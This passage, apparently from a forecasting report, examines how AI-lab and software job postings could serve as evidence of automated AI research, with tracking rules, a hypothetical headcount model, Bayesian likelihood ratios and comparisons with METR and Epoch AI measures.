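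4. **Record when each posting first appears and when it disappears.** These dates give the number of new postings and how long they last. A posting that disappears may have led to a hire, but the lab may also have cancelled the job or rewritten the advertisement. If a nearly identical one appears the following week, treat it as the same posting.

5. **Mark advertisements that cover many places.** Programmes such as Anthropic's fellowship belong in a separate column, with the number of places if the lab states it. Otherwise a lab could replace 20 junior research jobs with one advertisement for a cohort of 20 and appear to have stopped recruiting beginners.

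6. **Record the minimum experience, and keep blanks separate from zeros.** If the text gives a range, use the lower figure every time. Report the share of postings with no figure alongside the average, since the Chinese data show how much the treatment of blanks can matter. Seniority words such as "Staff" should have their own column, because a lab can raise the experience it asks for without changing the title.

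7. **Separate directing agents from building them.** A search for "agent" works badly at a company that makes agents. DeepSeek's "Agent Harness R&D Engineer", for example, develops the software that surrounds an agent. What matters here is whether the employee will hand their own work to agents and check the results. Copying the relevant sentence into the record lets someone else review the decision.

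8. **Report counts and shares together.** For each group, give the number of openings, the number of new postings and the share of the total, with an estimate of the group's staff if there is one. A second set of shares that leaves out sales would make labs such as DeepMind easier to compare with the rest.

Even a careful record of job postings will miss changes in hiring that the postings don't mention. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's study used a program to classify interviewers' notes on several thousand people hired since 2024. The share of notes on technical candidates that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5 to about 15 percent, and interviewers also paid more attention to independence and judgement. Applicants could have faced these new standards in interviews even if the posting hadn't changed from the year before.

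The numbers will also be small enough for chance to matter. If 10 of a lab's 50 research openings are for juniors, a single team that fills five of them in one week will halve the junior count. Averaging over three months helps, as does checking whether several teams changed at once. A fall across most research teams that lasts after the lab has filled its current openings is much harder to dismiss as chance than a drop between two snapshots.

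## Using postings in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasting automated AI research from job postings takes four inferences, and each one loses information. A forecaster has to estimate employers' demand for engineers from their postings, then use that demand to estimate how much engineering AI does, use that share to estimate how much AI research AI does, and use that estimate to predict how fast AI will progress.

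### From a posting to the speed of progress

| Inference | What can break it |
|---|---|
| Fewer postings mean employers want fewer engineers | Fewer staff are leaving, or employers are recruiting without advertising |
| Lower demand for engineers means AI does more of the engineering | A slump can lower demand without AI, and cheaper software can raise it while AI does more |
| AI doing more engineering means AI does more AI research | Engineering is only part of research |
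| AI doing more research means faster progress | Labs may run short of computing power, or people may still have to do the slowest tasks |

Earlier sections covered the first two rows. For the step from engineering to research, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between two roles. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, decide which ones deserve computing power and interpret surprising results. Software postings provide evidence only about the engineers' work.

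Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes six and a half weeks, so research moves about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would move only about 1.7 times as fast.

The figure of eight comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, calculated what this implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double a researcher's output in every model Kwa tried. The gain is smaller in the example because the researcher there produces only 1.5 times as much code a year. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, and Kwa notes that some colleagues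 at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The step from automated research to faster progress is the most disputed. Toner and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. Each improvement could speed up the next until progress explodes. The improvements could shrink until progress levels off, even with AI doing most of the work. Tasks that AI can't do could limit the overall pace. Or people could keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so progress might be fast but would still depend on them. A rise in AI's share of research would fit all four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that labs may need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

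The evidence for this step has become much stronger since the workshop. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

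### Researcher headcount and its alternatives

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. Metric 11, the headcount of AI researchers, is the closest to job postings. It covers the number and seniority of researchers on each team at each frontier lab, and how much their performance varies. It excludes business staff and people who build products on top of existing models.

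A fall in headcount would suggest automation because a small group with AI tools could be doing work that used to take many people. A widening performance gap between researchers would be another sign, since some will probably get much more out of the tools than others. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating performance from salaries or from the computing power each researcher gets.

They also list the measure's limits. Headcount can fall because funding runs out, the labour market changes or the company switches strategy. Performance is hard to measure in research, where a breakthrough may follow a long period with few visible results. Headcount may also stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete.

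The main advantage of headcount is that outsiders can estimate it. Labs have exact staff records, but anyone can count researchers' profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, and Chan and colleagues recommend headcount as one of the first measures for independent groups to try. Job postings are a less direct measure, because they miss departures and people hired without advertising.

Two of the other measures would work better while automation is still partial. Capital's share of research spending is

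compute costs for research ÷ all research spending × 100.

A lab that spends $800 million on computing power and $200 million on staff has a capital share of 80 percent. Spending more on AI agents can raise the share even while the lab is still hiring. But the share would also rise to 90 percent if the lab spent another $1 billion on a larger training run without automating any work. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of what the computing power is used for.

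How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of automation. Software on their computers would classify their activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or checking an agent's output. If coding fell from 40 to 10 percent of the week and supervising agents took up the difference, that would be strong evidence of automation even if headcount stayed constant. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and a change in the lab's priorities could also shift how people spend their week.

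Only the labs can collect good data on spending and time. Chan and colleagues consider the spending figures moderately sensitive, and they warn that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

### Why hiring may rise until late

The strongest reason not to rely on postings is that a lab may keep hiring researchers while AI takes over most of their work. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) explain in *O-Ring Automation* that when tasks depend on each other, automating some of them makes the rest more valuable, so workers' total income can rise under partial automation. For example, if a researcher spends four days a week coding and one day choosing experiments, an AI that does all the coding frees the whole week for choosing experiments. The lab can then run five times as many experiments per researcher, which gives it a good reason to hire more researchers.

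A hypothetical lab starts with 100 researchers and runs 100 projects a year. Each project costs $1 million in researchers' time and $0.25 million in computing power. AI then does a growing share of the human work at no extra cost. Whenever the cost of a project halves, the lab runs four times as many.

| Human work done by AI | Cost per project | Projects | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.25m | 100 | 100 |
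| 25% | $1.00m | 156 | 117 |
| 50% | $0.75m | 278 | 139 |
| 75% | $0.50m | 625 | 156 |
| 90% | $0.35m | 1,276 | 128 |
| 95% | $0.30m | 1,736 | 87 |
| 99% | $0.26m | 2,311 | 23 |

Headcount peaks when AI does three-quarters of the work and doesn't drop below its starting level until AI does about 94 percent. Anyone waiting for the lab to shrink below that level would notice automation only when it was nearly complete.

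Postings would give somewhat more warning, because they depend on how fast headcount grows. The lab adds 17 researchers in the first step, 22 in the second and 17 in the third, so its hiring slows once AI does more than about half of the work. The length of the warning depends on how quickly AI takes over the rest.

The result also depends on how strongly the lab responds to cheaper research. If halving the cost only doubled the number of projects, headcount would fall from the start, reaching 83 by the time AI did half the work. A shortage of chips could have the same effect by limiting how many projects the lab can run. Frontier labs are well funded and compete with each other, so a strong response seems more likely, but nobody has measured the response.

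Toner and colleagues give another reason why employment could lag behind automation. If automation moves quickly, AI could sideline researchers before the lab changes whom it hires or fires. The researchers would still be on the payroll, and the lab might still be advertising some of their jobs.

### Does the mix of jobs change first?

One could reply that forecasters should watch the mix of jobs instead of the total. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks roughly by how hard they expect them to be to automate, from engineering, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting strategy. If AI automates the tasks in that order, a lab should become less interested in hiring people for the easier tasks while it is still recruiting for the harder ones. Toner and colleagues give the example of a lab that lays off entry-level research engineers and hires research scientists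 instead, which could mean it expects AI to take over the engineers' work soon.

At Anthropic, junior technical postings fell especially sharply from December 2025, while the technical staff as a whole kept growing. This one case fits the reply's prediction that the mix would change without the total falling.

The timing of the change in postings is less impressive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous year and a half. The postings therefore changed about two months into the period of faster progress. The change may have come before most of AI's contribution to that progress, because METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders could also see the change long before METR published its assessment in November 2026.

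The wider software market is a counterexample to the reply. American employers also shifted from junior to senior developers in 2023, when AI tools could do little of a junior developer's job. The more likely causes were a surplus of experienced applicants and remote work. A forecaster who treated that shift as a sign of automation would have warned of automation about two years too early.

Required skills are no more reliable on their own, because employers can add a line about AI without changing the job. The balance between research and engineering jobs is a more promising signal. A slump or a surplus of applicants would probably affect both, so if a lab stopped advertising for engineers but kept advertising for scientists, the change would be harder to explain without AI. But this signal hasn't been properly tested yet, because Denain and Hutcheson give research's share of openings for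 only one date.

### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn these doubts into a number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For example, the hypothesis might be that within a year AI will do nearly all the research at some frontier lab. A starting probability of 10 percent, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, gives odds of 1 to 9.

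- If the evidence is 1.5 times as likely under automation, the odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14 percent.
- If it is ten times as likely, they become 10 to 9, a probability of 53 percent.

A fall in software postings would have a likelihood ratio of ten if it happened in, say, 80 percent of cases where automation was close and only 8 percent of cases where it wasn't. That is hard to believe given the record since 2022, because software postings on Indeed fell by about two-thirds from their peak, and the fall began before ChatGPT existed. If postings turn late, as one objection holds, a fall might not even be likely when automation is close.

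Chaining inferences together weakens the evidence further. In this invented example, each step on its own has a ratio of 2:

- AI does much of the economy's software engineering with a probability of 80 percent if automated AI research is close, and 40 percent if it isn't.
- Junior software postings fall with a probability of 60 percent if AI does much of the engineering, and 30 percent if it doesn't.

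If automated research is close, the probability of a fall in junior postings is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54 percent. If it isn't, the probability is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 42 percent. The ratio for the whole chain is 54/42, or about 1.3, so a fall would raise the forecast from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. If junior postings didn't fall, the forecast would drop to about 8 percent.

A survey of forecasters gives a rough idea of how far evidence much stronger than job postings should move a forecast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) gave a median probability of 8 percent that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. The median rose to 18 percent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. A change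 in postings for developers at banks and retailers is much less direct evidence, so its likelihood ratio should be much closer to 1.

A ratio between 1 and 1.2 seems reasonable for a fall in total software postings, and about 1.3 for a shift away from junior roles. The same shift at several frontier labs might justify a ratio of 2, because those are the relevant employers and a general tech slump is a less likely cause. These numbers are judgements, but only unusual assumptions would bring any of them near 10.

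Forecasters can easily exaggerate weak evidence by counting it more than once. If a forecaster applied a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to each of six monthly readings, the probability would climb from 10 to 56 percent. But one cut in hiring can keep postings low for all six months, so the later readings add little evidence. Several datasets that collect the same advertisements also add little beyond the first. A forecaster who already knows how fast the labs' models are improving also learns less from postings.

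### Postings and other indicators

METR's measurements of task length are probably the best-known alternative to job postings. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours.

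This can give an earlier warning than postings, since a model has to be able to do the work before an employer can hand it over, and a hiring slump can't affect the result. But the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most research. The tasks METR used in mid-2026 also couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a weakness would give labs a reason to keep hiring experienced researchers.

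Experiments can measure how much AI speeds people up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but random assignment makes its result much easier to interpret than a change in hiring.

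Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET lists only 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists, the nearest occupation, and the first is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's category for running experiments and systems, for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computer clusters working. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement.

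The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and averaging them could mislead. If 59 of 60 tasks scored 5 and the last scored 0, the average would be 4.9, but research might still move only as fast as people could do the last task. Some tasks, such as writing memos, could also disappear because AI systems may not need them. The list could still make lab postings more useful, because a researcher could sort openings by Epoch AI's categories and check whether labs stop advertising for tasks whose ratings rise. If they don't, either the ratings are too high or people are still the bottleneck in those tasks.

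Labs' own disclosures bear more directly on the question than any of these, but labs choose what to disclose and how to word it. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version of the document was just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. The factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company will meet when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met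 it.

Outside reviews help, but they depend on the lab's permission. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

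Job postings add little to what METR has already found about Anthropic. They are more useful for studying labs that haven't given an outside reviewer similar access, because a lab has to describe the people it wants to recruit.

No published forecast of automated AI research seems to use job-posting data. Epoch AI says forecasters mostly extend trends in what is easy to measure. *Situational Awareness* extended the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and *AI 2027* extended the trend in METR's time horizons. Toner and colleagues include employment patterns at AI labs in their list of indicators, but don't mark them as especially valuable or especially easy to collect. They consider employment at other companies an even more indirect signal.

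### Thresholds set in advance

A forecaster who uses postings should decide beforehand what would count as a signal. Otherwise almost any movement can seem to confirm an existing view, since a fall could be read as AI replacing people and a rise as AI making them more valuable. The table gives sample signals. The likelihood ratios are judgements based on the arguments above, and the last column applies each one to the 10 percent starting probability.

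| Threshold | What it would suggest | What it wouldn't show | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed's software index falls 15 percent in six months, while its index for all jobs falls less than 5 percent | Employers want fewer developers relative to other staff | That AI is the cause | 1.1 | 11% |
| The junior share of software postings falls by a fifth in a year, while total software postings rise | AI is doing some beginners' work, or employers have become choosier | That AI can do research | 1.3 | 13% |
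| The junior share of research and research engineering openings halves in a year at three frontier labs, while the total holds steady or rises | Labs need fewer people for routine engineering and experiments | That AI can choose what to research | 2 | 18% |
| Research engineering openings halve in six months at three labs, while research openings hold steady | AI is doing much of the labs' engineering | That progress will speed up, since computing power may limit it | 2.5 | 22% |
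| Openings of both kinds halve in six months at three labs that are still raising money and releasing models | People may no longer be the bottleneck | That there is still time to prepare | 3 | 25% |
| None of these happens within a year | Automation is slightly less likely to be close | That it is far away, since hiring may rise until late | 0.9 | 9% |

The thresholds for labs overlap, so a forecaster should apply only the highest ratio whose threshold the postings have met. Each lab should have at least 30 relevant openings at the start, averaged over three months, so that one team filling its jobs can't trigger the rule. "Junior" needs a fixed definition, such as three years of required experience or less, and postings that state no requirement should be left out. The forecaster should also record the data source and the date of the first reading.

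Testing the rules on old data gives a rough idea of how often they raise false alarms. Among software postings that stated a requirement, the junior share fell from 28.9 to 22.2 percent between October 2022 and October 2023, a relative drop of 23 percent. That drop would have met the second threshold if the junior share were the only criterion, but the full rule would not have been triggered because total software postings were falling that year.

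The rule for junior openings at labs may already be partly met. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen by more than half, so Anthropic could well count as one of the three labs. If hiring records or staff profiles show that two more labs are also hiring fewer juniors, that would be enough to raise the forecast.
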